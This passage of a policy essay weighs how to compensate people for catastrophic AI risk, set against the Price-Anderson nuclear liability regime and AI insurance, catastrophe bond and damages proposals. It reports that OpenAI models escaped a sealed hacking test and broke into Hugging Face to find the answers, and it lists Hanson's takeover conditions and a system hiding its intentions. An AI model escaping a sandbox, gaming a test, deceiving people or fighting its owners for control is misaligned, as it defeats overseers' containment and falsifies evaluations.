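The median expert in the survey that Lawfare cites put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent. Growth of 10 percent could justify slightly less risk than that when γ is 2, and far less when γ is 3. With longer lives, the acceptable risk is at least 26.5 percent, which is above the top of Dario Amodei's range for catastrophe. So if γ is 2 or more, which Jones finds more plausible than 1, the case for repayment in kind depends mostly on medicine.

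The model also simplifies who gets repaid by giving everyone the same consumption, so no survivor ends up poorer. Jones does observe that poor people would accept more danger for a higher standard of living than rich people would. His measure of welfare also includes people not yet born. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk in the case of infinite consumption and longer lives rises above 90 percent, partly because a lower death rate means a larger population. But however much a planner values those future people, their extra years don't compensate anyone whose life is at risk now.

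### A calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, and his conclusion is much more favorable to AI. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually if nothing changes.

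His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If its medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent if success added only 20 years.

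The argument also depends on valuing a distant year of life as much as the next one. Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Some of his models discount future years by 3 percent annually. That rate lowers the acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 44 percent when the choice is between launching now and never launching.

Society could also wait for safer technology. Suppose that the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes in that time. In Bostrom's model, the best delay without discounting is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, each year of waiting removes more risk, and the best delay is more than nine years. In more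 detailed versions, the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, while researchers study the actual system.

Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He especially worries that politicians might take it literally. In the paper's online discussion, a reader objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things people care about, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. The reply was that people do care about these things, but that it is reasonable to study one part of a complicated moral question at a time.

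Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would gain in expectation at any risk below 80 percent. For someone with 60 years left, the limit would be 25 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the same benefit would more than compensate the first person but leave the second much worse off. Developers could pay the second person more money, but they can't adjust the benefit of a cure for aging to suit each person.

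### Whether a hoped-for benefit counts as payment

A good enough chance of a long and healthy life could, judged in advance, fully compensate a person for the danger from AI. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably prefer that chance to any sum of money. AI's benefits should therefore count as possible compensation even when they aren't money.

Bostrom's patient can expect to benefit if the operation succeeds, but someone who survives the arrival of superintelligence might not be able to afford its medicine, or might live in a country that never gets it. If a person has only a 10 percent chance of receiving the treatments after a successful launch, and otherwise lives 40 more years as before, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it falls to 25 percent. A guarantee of access would be worth a great deal, but no developer has given one.

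People would also have to buy many of the benefits. If a patient would have paid up to $80,000 for a treatment and its price is $50,000, only the remaining $30,000 can count as compensation for the danger. And if, as Soares suggested, a safer group could deliver the same cure a little later, only the earlier access counts. That may be worth a lot to someone who is dying, but much less to a healthy 20-year-old.

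An employer who tells workers that the company's success will probably raise their wages someday is not giving them hazard pay. The workers cannot demand the raise if it never comes, and the employer has a strong incentive to exaggerate its chances. Similarly, the expected benefits of AI give people a reason to welcome the technology, but nobody owes them anything if the benefits go elsewhere.

Developers could change that by giving people enforceable rights, such as guaranteed access to treatments or a stake in a public wealth fund. But these rights, like promised shares of a developer's future gains, would count as advance payment only if people could sell them today.

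## How nuclear liability pools work and whom they pay

Nuclear power companies already share the cost of a possible catastrophe. Unlike the hoped-for benefits of AI, their arrangements give people a legal claim to money, but only after they are harmed. The main example is the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which several proposals for AI developers copy.

### Why Congress capped what the industry could owe

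Until 1954 the federal government held a monopoly on nuclear energy. When Congress let private companies in, the potential damage from an accident deterred them. A 1957 report by the Atomic Energy Commission, then the industry's regulator, estimated that the worst accident at a fairly small reactor could kill 3,400 people immediately, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage (roughly $80 billion in today's money). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), insurers would sell no more than $60 million of liability coverage per plant. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), industry spokesmen told lawmakers that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that companies would withdraw unless Congress limited their liability.

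Congress capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Plant owners had to buy all the insurance they could get, and the government promised up to $500 million more. In the Atomic Energy Commission's worst case, that $560 million would have covered 8% of the property damage, leaving nothing for the dead and injured.

Congress hoped to need the cap for only ten years, but has kept renewing it. In 1975 it began to shift the cost from taxpayers to the industry by making every reactor owner contribute after an accident at any plant. By 1978 an accident that reached the $560 million cap would have cost the owners of the 63 private reactors $315 million, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. As more reactors opened and Congress raised the owners' contributions, the government's share for large reactors disappeared.

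### Who would pay today

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country split the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Lawyers call these payments retrospective premiums because owners owe them only after an accident. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the pool, including one that has closed, the most that the industry can owe for one accident is:

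$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

The table applies these rules to accidents of different sizes at a single reactor.

| Damage to the public | Paid by the site's insurance | Paid for each of the 95 reactors | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $15.8 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
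| $90 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $73.7 billion |

Reactor owners pay only insurance premiums before an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the maximum would take almost seven years. A federal court must also approve a plan for distributing the money before more than 15 percent of it is paid out, partly to save some for people who fall ill later.

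Victims would depend on Congress for compensation above the cap. The Act commits Congress to "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate," but doesn't specify an amount or source of funds. Congress has helped disaster victims without such a commitment. After a shipment of fertilizer exploded in Texas City in 1947, Congress took until 1955 to pass a relief act.

The Act was due to expire for new reactors at the end of 2025, but in 2024 Congress extended it to December 31, 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). Reactors that already have coverage keep it for as long as they operate. The two-layer structure has not changed since the extension (Rispoli, *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, 2026). The law adjusts the retrospective premium for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023.

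Smaller reactors could weaken the pool. A reactor under 100 megawatts contributes nothing to the shared layer and needs at most $74 million of insurance. The government covers the gap between that insurance and a total limit of $560 million, the figure Congress chose in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists several planned reactors below 100 megawatts, including an 80-megawatt design for a site in Texas. If many companies build reactors of this size, the number of plants that could have an accident will grow faster than the number that would help pay for one. In 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule that would speed up licensing for very small reactors and amend its regulations on financial protection.

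### Liability without fault, and all of it on the operator

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it even if they were careful. In the 1960s nobody knew whether state courts would apply that standard to reactors. In 1966 Congress required plant owners to give up most of their legal defenses after a serious release of radiation, rather than rewriting state law. An owner can't argue that it took every precaution, that the victim was careless, or that people who live near a reactor have accepted the danger. A victim still has to show that the accident caused the harm and how much the harm cost.

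The Act also channels liability to the plant's owner. Someone with radiation sickness doesn't have to find out whether the utility, the construction firm or the valve manufacturer was at fault. American law still allows victims to hold a supplier responsible, but the plant's coverage pays the damages. In most other countries with nuclear power, victims can sue only the operator.

Channelling simplifies claims, and it was essential to getting plants built. An executive at Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, testified that he would recommend building reactors even without the Act, but that several suppliers had told him they would not take part without it. Channelling also works against safety, because a supplier that faces no claims has less reason to be careful. The operator can make up for this by inspecting parts and writing strict contracts, but only if it knows enough to spot the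 supplier's mistakes.

Investors can still doubt that they are protected from liability. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that Japan's part in a plan to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because Japan's state-backed lenders feared they might have to pay for a meltdown. American officials promised orally that the lenders would have no liability, but writing this into law could take months or years.

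### Agreements between countries

National law does little for foreigners harmed by a nuclear accident. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 and spread radiation over much of Europe, the Soviet Union, which belonged to no nuclear liability convention, paid foreign victims nothing. The three main agreements on accidents that cross borders all combine strict liability with channelling, require operators to hold insurance or other security, and normally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. They differ in how much money they guarantee and who provides it.

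| Agreement | Main members | Minimum for the operator or its country | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention (1960), as revised | Mostly western European countries | €700 million from the operator | Under a supplementary convention that most members have joined, the host country raises the total to €1.2 billion and the members together raise it to €1.5 billion |
| Vienna Convention (1963) | Countries in eastern Europe, Latin America and elsewhere | $5 million at the 1963 price of gold; about $400 million for members that accepted a 1997 revision | None |
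| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) | The United States, Japan, Canada, India and others | About $400 million, which the host country must guarantee | All members contribute to a shared fund |

The first two sets of amounts are minimums, and countries can require more. Japan and Germany put no limit on what an operator owes. National rules vary widely, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists them in a table, *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

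The Convention on Supplementary Compensation took effect in 2015. For an accident in the United States, its shared fund would add only about $57 million, or a third of 1 percent of the $16.3 billion from American sources. It could matter much more in a country with a small domestic fund. Half its money is reserved for victims in other countries. The American contribution is supposed to come from companies that supply nuclear equipment, under a formula that the Department of Energy was still developing in 2025. Channelling spares those companies from lawsuits, but they would have to contribute to the fund even if they had nothing to do with the accident.

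Even the €1.5 billion available under the Paris system is only about a tenth of the American cap. None of these agreements alone would come close to covering a $90 billion accident.

### The neighbors who challenged the cap

In 1973, an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building sued the company and the federal regulator. They argued that the liability cap was unconstitutional because an accident could destroy their property with no assurance that they would be adequately compensated.

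A federal trial court agreed. It held that the $560 million cap had no rational relation to the damage an accident might do, that it encouraged carelessness, and that residents received nothing in return for losing their right to sue for more. It also thought it unfair for the people injured in an accident to bear the cost of nuclear power while society as a whole benefited.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978. It first had to decide whether the residents had suffered an injury that entitled them to sue, since neither plant had yet had an accident. The trial court had counted both the danger of an accident and the residents' present fear of radiation among their injuries. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, left open whether exposing people to the risk of a disaster injures them before it happens. He found sufficient injury in the small amounts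 of radiation the plants would release and in their heating of two lakes that people used for recreation. Justice Potter Stewart, who would have dismissed the case, called it "sheer speculation" that a major accident would ever occur.

Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He admitted that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, because nobody could know how much an accident would cost. But experts considered an accident above $560 million extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to act if one happened. He also rejected the claim that the cap encouraged carelessness. The cap left the licensing rules as strict as before, and the utility itself would lose a great deal, perhaps everything, in an accident.

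He had a stronger answer to the complaint that residents got nothing in return. They had gained a guaranteed fund and no longer had to prove fault. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the country's largest utilities, could pay only about $200 million in damages before becoming insolvent. An unlimited claim against Duke might therefore have been worth less than a limited claim on the fund. The residents replied that Congress could have provided the same fund and waiver of defenses in a fairer law that paid more. That seems right as a criticism of the policy, but the Court asked only whether the substitute was reasonable.

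The residents also argued that without the Act there would be no nuclear plants and so no accidents. On this view, Congress could not claim to have given them a better remedy for a danger it had created. Burger rejected the premise that they had ever had a right to be free of nuclear power. He held that before 1957 they had only the right to sue for particular harms.

Under McCarthy's Risk Thesis, people have a right that others not put them in danger. The residents would therefore lose something on the day the reactors started, and a fund that pays after an accident would not fully replace it. The Court instead adopted the view that people have only a right to redress, so a large enough fund is all anyone owes them. It was interpreting the American Constitution, which leaves the moral question open.

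### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nine months after the decision, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Money from the first layer of insurance, then $140 million, was available to pregnant women and families with young children by the time the governor advised them to leave the area. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. The families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action by residents over economic losses.

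The litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total at about $71 million, including legal costs. Insurers paid all of it, using about half of the money in the first layer. No American accident has ever reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly 95 payments from competing companies would arrive, or whether a utility in financial trouble could make them.

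The March 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan was a much harder test. An earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to release radiation, and people as far as 30 miles away had to evacuate. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), liable without limit, but required it to have only 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion at the time) of financial security for the site. Private insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid this sum under a separate agreement with the company.

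According to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, damages have since exceeded $90 billion, about 60 times the secured amount. TEPCO could not have paid that by itself, so the government set up a fund that supplied the company with money for victims, to be recovered over decades from TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities. The government took control of TEPCO in 2012. Japan made the other utilities share the cost, as American reactor owners would, but it imposed this arrangement only after the accident.

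Fukushima's victims could collect from TEPCO because the state chose to keep the company solvent and could afford to; unlimited liability alone did not produce enough money. In the United States, damage to three reactors would raise the liability limit to $47.8 billion, because the country's reactor owners would owe a retrospective premium for each damaged reactor. That would cover a little more than half of damages as large as Fukushima's, and Congress would decide what to do about the rest.

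### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson say it subsidizes nuclear power, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents and can sell electricity for less than its full cost. Supporters answer that the Act has cost taxpayers very little. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* says the Act benefits the public "at minimal cost to the taxpayer," makes funds readily available, and speeds up payment by sending claims to one court.

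The low cost so far doesn't refute the critics. A homeowner who receives free fire insurance has received something valuable even if the house never burns down. The subsidy is better measured by the losses above the cap that people can expect in an average year:

chance of an accident × (damage − cap)

If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that costs $90 billion, and liability is capped at $16.3 billion, the expected uncovered loss is about $7.4 million per reactor each year. That is nearly seven times the average premium for a site with one reactor, and it adds up to about $700 million a year for all 94 licensed reactors. The assumed accident rate is close to the worldwide record of two major disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation.

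The $7.4 million comes to less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour when spread over the output of a typical large reactor. The federal estimate for electricity from a new nuclear plant is 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the subsidy would be about 1 percent of the cost. It would fall to about 0.1 percent if American reactors were ten times safer than the worldwide record suggests, as their owners might well argue, but rise to about 7 percent if the worst accident would cost $500 billion. A private insurer would also charge more than the expected loss because the risk is so large and uncertain.

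Official estimates in the 1970s implied a much smaller subsidy. A 1975 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of an accident causing about $14 billion in damage at 1 in a billion per reactor per year. At those odds, losses above the $560 million cap from such an accident would have averaged about $13 a year per reactor. Companies that trusted that estimate would have had little need for the cap. Their suppliers insisted on the cap, which suggests that they did not trust the estimate, or at least would not risk their businesses on it.

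On the evidence, Price-Anderson leaves victims better off than suing a company that couldn't pay, and this is the most persuasive defense of the Act. Without it, a utility that caused a $10 billion accident would probably go bankrupt after paying a small part of the bill. Under the Act, the industry would pay the whole $10 billion. Bankruptcy would have limited the utility's own losses anyway, so the Act's cap on liability mainly helps suppliers and others with enough money to be worth suing. The Act is still a subsidy compared with a law that required the same pool and also made the industry pay for any damage above it.

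### Nothing for the danger itself

Plant owners pay premiums to insurers. The pool pays people who live near a plant only if an accident harms them or forces them to spend money, although some towns that host nuclear sites receive separate payments. It covers injury, illness, death, property damage and evacuation costs. After the Three Mile Island accident, families who left their homes were reimbursed for their expenses.

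Japan came closer to paying for exposure. TEPCO paid modest sums to residents of some areas outside the evacuation zone, including people who had stayed, partly to compensate them for their fear of radiation. But these payments came after a release, and nobody had paid these residents for the risk of one during the 40 years before it.

These schemes resemble McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule, which replaces payment for a risk with a guarantee to compensate whoever is harmed. Unlike McCarthy's guarantee, which covers the whole harm, Price-Anderson's stops at the cap. Households can't insure themselves against harm above the cap, because every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents. They bear that part of the risk without being paid before or after an accident, unless Congress decides to help.

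A government could keep the pool for losses below the cap and have reactor owners pay people in advance for the risk of losses above it. If a million people shared the $7.4 million a year of expected uncovered loss from a nearby reactor, each would receive $7.40 a year. They might well demand more to accept the risk, and such small payments would be expensive to administer relative to their size.

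## Proposals for AI liability pools, insurance and catastrophe bonds

Most proposals to make AI developers pay for catastrophes follow the same sequence as nuclear law. Developers or investors commit money before an accident, and the people harmed receive it afterward.

The best argument for waiting until after an accident to pay, as Jeb's case suggested, is that the money then goes to the people who need it. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people in a country of 300 million. If we value each life at $10 million, then for the same expected cost we could give everyone about 3 cents in advance or give each bereaved family $10 million afterward.

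Committing the money early protects those families if the accident bankrupts the developer, and it can also restrain the developer beforehand. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil suggests that lawmakers require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk could not release the system. Soares hoped that a price on risk would stop developers in much the same way, but recognized that insurers would charge very little to cover extinction.

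### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

Cristian Trout, who has since joined a company that sells AI insurance, adapted the nuclear model to disasters that insurers could still cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Much as in nuclear law, liability would be strict and limited, and developers would have to insure against it. Victims could claim only against the developer, not the business that used the model.

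Trout mentions $200 billion as a possible limit on liability, about twelve times the American nuclear cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so victims would receive more under a legal limit set well above what the company could pay itself and backed by insurance. Trout also argues that raising the limit much further would only reduce how much developers do, without making them more careful.

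Weil opposes copying the cap on nuclear accident liability for AI. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the full cost of the worst outcomes. That seems right if the best precaution available is developing and deploying less AI.

Compulsory insurance could also correct for optimism. The companies that lead the race may well be those that most underestimate the danger, and premiums would make them pay now for a risk they might otherwise dismiss. Insurers would have reason to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Trout cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body. When a utility's two top executives ignored warnings, the institute shared those warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator,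 which led to both executives being fired.

In a later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout is less concerned about bankruptcy, because the largest technology companies could probably pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout now puts more weight on the race for market share, underinvestment in safety research and overconfident founders. The revised mandate would require only a few leading developers to carry insurance, each with at least about $2 billion of coverage, and only for catastrophic risks. They could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has little reason to restrain it.

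After talking with insurers, Trout expected that some would sell a few hundred million dollars of coverage for 6 to 10 percent of that amount. The market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they owned together. If developers didn't, the government would force insurance companies to offer the coverage jointly.

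### Making competitors share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), published in Lawfare, proposes that if an AI company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the other leading developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

If a company caused a $125 billion accident, about as costly as Hurricane Katrina, and could pay only $50 billion, a liability pool would divide the remaining $75 billion among its competitors according to the risk each one poses. Four competitors that account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the risk posed by the rest of the industry would owe $30 billion, $22.5 billion, $15 billion and $7.5 billion. The prospect of these bills would give each company a reason to watch the others and share safety tools with them.

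Sharing liability among competitors could also make a company careless, because others would pay for part of its mistakes. The simplest safeguard is to collect from competitors only after the responsible company has run out of money. But Friedman notes that society might want to keep that company in business, for example if it were close to an important safety breakthrough. In that case, competitors could lend it the money to pay damages. Friedman also argues that some carelessness could be useful, since companies that fear each other's recklessness will watch each other more closely. But they would need enough access to detect recklessness, and companies guard their research from competitors.

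Nobody would set money aside beforehand. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) points out that the same feature of American nuclear law leaves the whole nuclear industry with a large uninsured risk. An AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay. The paper suggests catastrophe bonds as a possibly safer way to raise the money.

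### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Reti and Weil developed the idea of catastrophe bonds for AI in their January 2026 article for AI Frontiers. An AI developer would issue a bond through a separate legal entity. Hedge funds and other large investors would buy it, and the entity would hold their money in safe assets that it could sell quickly. The developer would pay the investors interest every year. If a specified catastrophe happened, the entity would use some or all of the money to cover the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

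Choosing what triggers a bond's payout means trading speed against accuracy. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a set amount of resources, would release money sooner but might not correspond to real harm. A bond could also pay once AI-related losses across the industry passed a set total, but this would weaken each developer's incentive to avoid causing them. Reti and Weil favor a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

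They assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year, equivalent to a 1 in 50 annual chance of losing all of it. Because the risk is new and hard to model, investors would want extra interest of four to six times that expected loss:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support between $350 million and $500 million of coverage. At $10 million a life, the larger sum would compensate the families of 50 people. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 500 deaths.

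The interest rate would also depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so a safer company would pay less. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed, but investors could also stay away because a disaster would hurt their other technology holdings. The risk of extinction would not affect the price much, since investors would have no use for their money afterward whether or not they had bought the bond.

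### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Weil's plan for punitive damages would use smaller accidents to charge developers for catastrophes that nobody could compensate. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The drug harms 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. A jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

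0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each plaintiff would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. American courts are reluctant to approve punitive damages as high as 200 times the harm. They also usually require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove. Legislators could change both rules. Trout doubts that the threat would improve safety much in any case, because juries' estimates of the danger would vary so widely that a company might do better to spend its money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some such estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

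Robin Hanson's proposal in *Foom Liability* avoids asking a jury for that probability. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this is less likely than some people fear, and wants a policy that costs little if they are wrong. So many things have to go wrong in the scenario that there should be many smaller accidents in which only some of them do. Developers would owe more for accidents that came closer:

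D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. Lawmakers would choose both. N is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
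- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property from someone other than its owner.

If M is $1 million and F is 2, a developer whose accident does $10 million of harm would owe $11 million if none of the conditions contributed, $88 million if three did and $2.8 billion if all eight did. M matters most when an incident is frightening but does little damage. With all eight conditions and only $10,000 of harm, the developer would owe about $259 million, but less than $3 million if M were zero. Developers would be strictly liable, and those who might owe more than they had would need insurance.

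Damages under Hanson's formula would depend heavily on a court's judgment. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI models escaped a sealed hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. A court applying the formula to this incident would have to decide whether the models had fought OpenAI for control and whether OpenAI had monitored them negligently. With F at 2, answering yes to both would quadruple the damages.

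In a June 2024 addition, Hanson says that victims should receive "not much more than D" and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient." D is the whole amount owed, so Hanson presumably meant H, the harm they suffered. If the rest went to the general public, people who had been in danger but escaped harm would receive something, but only after an accident had happened and a court had found the developer liable.

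Both plans rely on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. Weil concedes that developers who expect few such accidents may rationally take too much risk. If only one in ten systems with Weil's 0.2 percent risk ever led to a lawsuit, developers would pay an average of $200 million for each $2 billion of expected harm, unless courts multiplied the award by ten. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that today's systems produce near misses. But a system capable of planning a takeover might behave well until it could succeed, so the most dangerous systems could produce the fewest near misses.

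### Fees paid before anything goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to charge for experiments that make dangerous viruses easier to spread. By 2012, researchers had created bird flu strains that could pass through the air between mammals, and critics feared that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic. A study for the American government quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only qualitatively, so officials couldn't calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risk. Farquhar and colleagues proposed converting only the risk into money and adding it to the cost of the research. Funders would then judge the scientific benefits as they always do, but against a cost that included the risk.

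At $10 million a life, an experiment with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a million people would have an expected cost of $1 million. If the work cost another $1 million, it would have to compete for funding as a $2 million project.

A laboratory could pay this price by buying liability insurance, and the insurer would compensate people harmed by an accident. Or a public body could estimate the risk and collect the charge itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this public charge could help pay for biosafety, defenses against misuse and the risk assessments. It would also cover cases in which nobody could prove who was responsible. After foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England in 2007, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent.

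Trout's fee for each AI training run works like the public charge. The government would set it by asking experts, including the developers themselves, how likely various disasters were. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents also predict what others will say. If experts predict that 10 percent of the group will put a risk above 1 in 100, and 25 percent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Because developers would have a reason to understate the danger, most respondents would be independent, and the government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Even if the method gets experts to say what they believe, it can't correct a mistake they all share.

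Trout would use the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research under a formula that favors projects with many backers. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four companies gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government, whereas the government would add nothing to a single company's contribution of $4 million.

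### Deterrence without compensation

The plans differ in who would receive money and in what would happen after an extinction.

| Proposal | Who receives money | When | If everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance (Trout) | People harmed | After an accident | The insurer pays nothing |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | People harmed | After the responsible company fails to cover the damage | The other companies pay nothing |
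| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | People harmed, while investors earn interest beforehand | After a trigger | Nobody can claim the money |
| Punitive damages (Weil) | Plaintiffs in a smaller accident | After a court award | The developer has paid only for earlier accidents |
| Damages formula (Hanson) | Victims of a smaller accident and a wider group | After a court award | The developer has paid only for earlier accidents |
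| Fee for each training run (Trout) | The government, then safety researchers | Around the time of training | The developer has already paid |
| Public charge on pathogen research (Farquhar and colleagues) | A public body | Before the research | The laboratory has already paid |

None of these plans would pay everyone at risk in advance, but they could still make developers more careful. A developer facing a $2 billion fee could halve it by halving the risk. If halving the risk cost $500 million, the developer would save $500 million overall, whether the fee went to researchers, the Treasury or everyone on Earth.

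The timing of the charge matters more for deterrence than who receives the money. A system might have a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident and a separate 1 percent chance of killing everyone. An insurer that covered all the damage would charge at least $100 million for the first risk and nothing for the second, because no one would be left to file a claim. A precaution that prevented only the extinction would therefore not reduce the premium. A fee based on expected harm would account for both risks.

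Trout argues that insurance can still help because some of the same failures could lead to either kind of disaster. That is plausible for weak security, which could let a criminal or a rogue system do harm, but less plausible for a system that hides its intentions until it is too powerful to stop.

Charges alone may also fail to stop a determined founder. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout uses this to argue a different point, that bankruptcy isn't the main problem.

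### Unknown prices and free government backing

Insurers set prices from past losses. AI has no record of catastrophic losses, and its record of smaller ones is too short and varied to price from. CSIS notes, for example, that false AI-generated content cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars in one case and the engineering firm Arup $25 million in another.

Compulsory insurance might therefore produce a market that sells policies without improving safety. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University found that cyber insurers competed more on price and coverage than on their customers' security, and routinely reimbursed ransoms. Trout replies that an insurer can set conditions even when it can't measure the risk precisely, and can at least charge larger operations more. A single mutual insurer would also face less pressure to lower its standards. But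 the developers would own it, and all of them would benefit if it underestimated extinction risk, because no claim would ever expose the mistake.

Government backing could solve the shortage of coverage, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that companies may take too much risk if taxpayers cover every loss above what insurers can bear. Trout answers that governments can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so developers already have some of this backing for free. Charging for it would make them more careful, but only if the charge depended on the risk. The American government based its fees for indemnifying nuclear plants on their maximum power output, so owners could not lower the fees by operating more safely.

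### Insurance and legislation in late 2026

For now, insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI coverage. CSIS reports that by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers haven't necessarily used those exclusions, and many existing policies still cover AI because the insurers who wrote them never considered it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers hadn't checked theirs. Specialist insurers offer AI coverage, but usually no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

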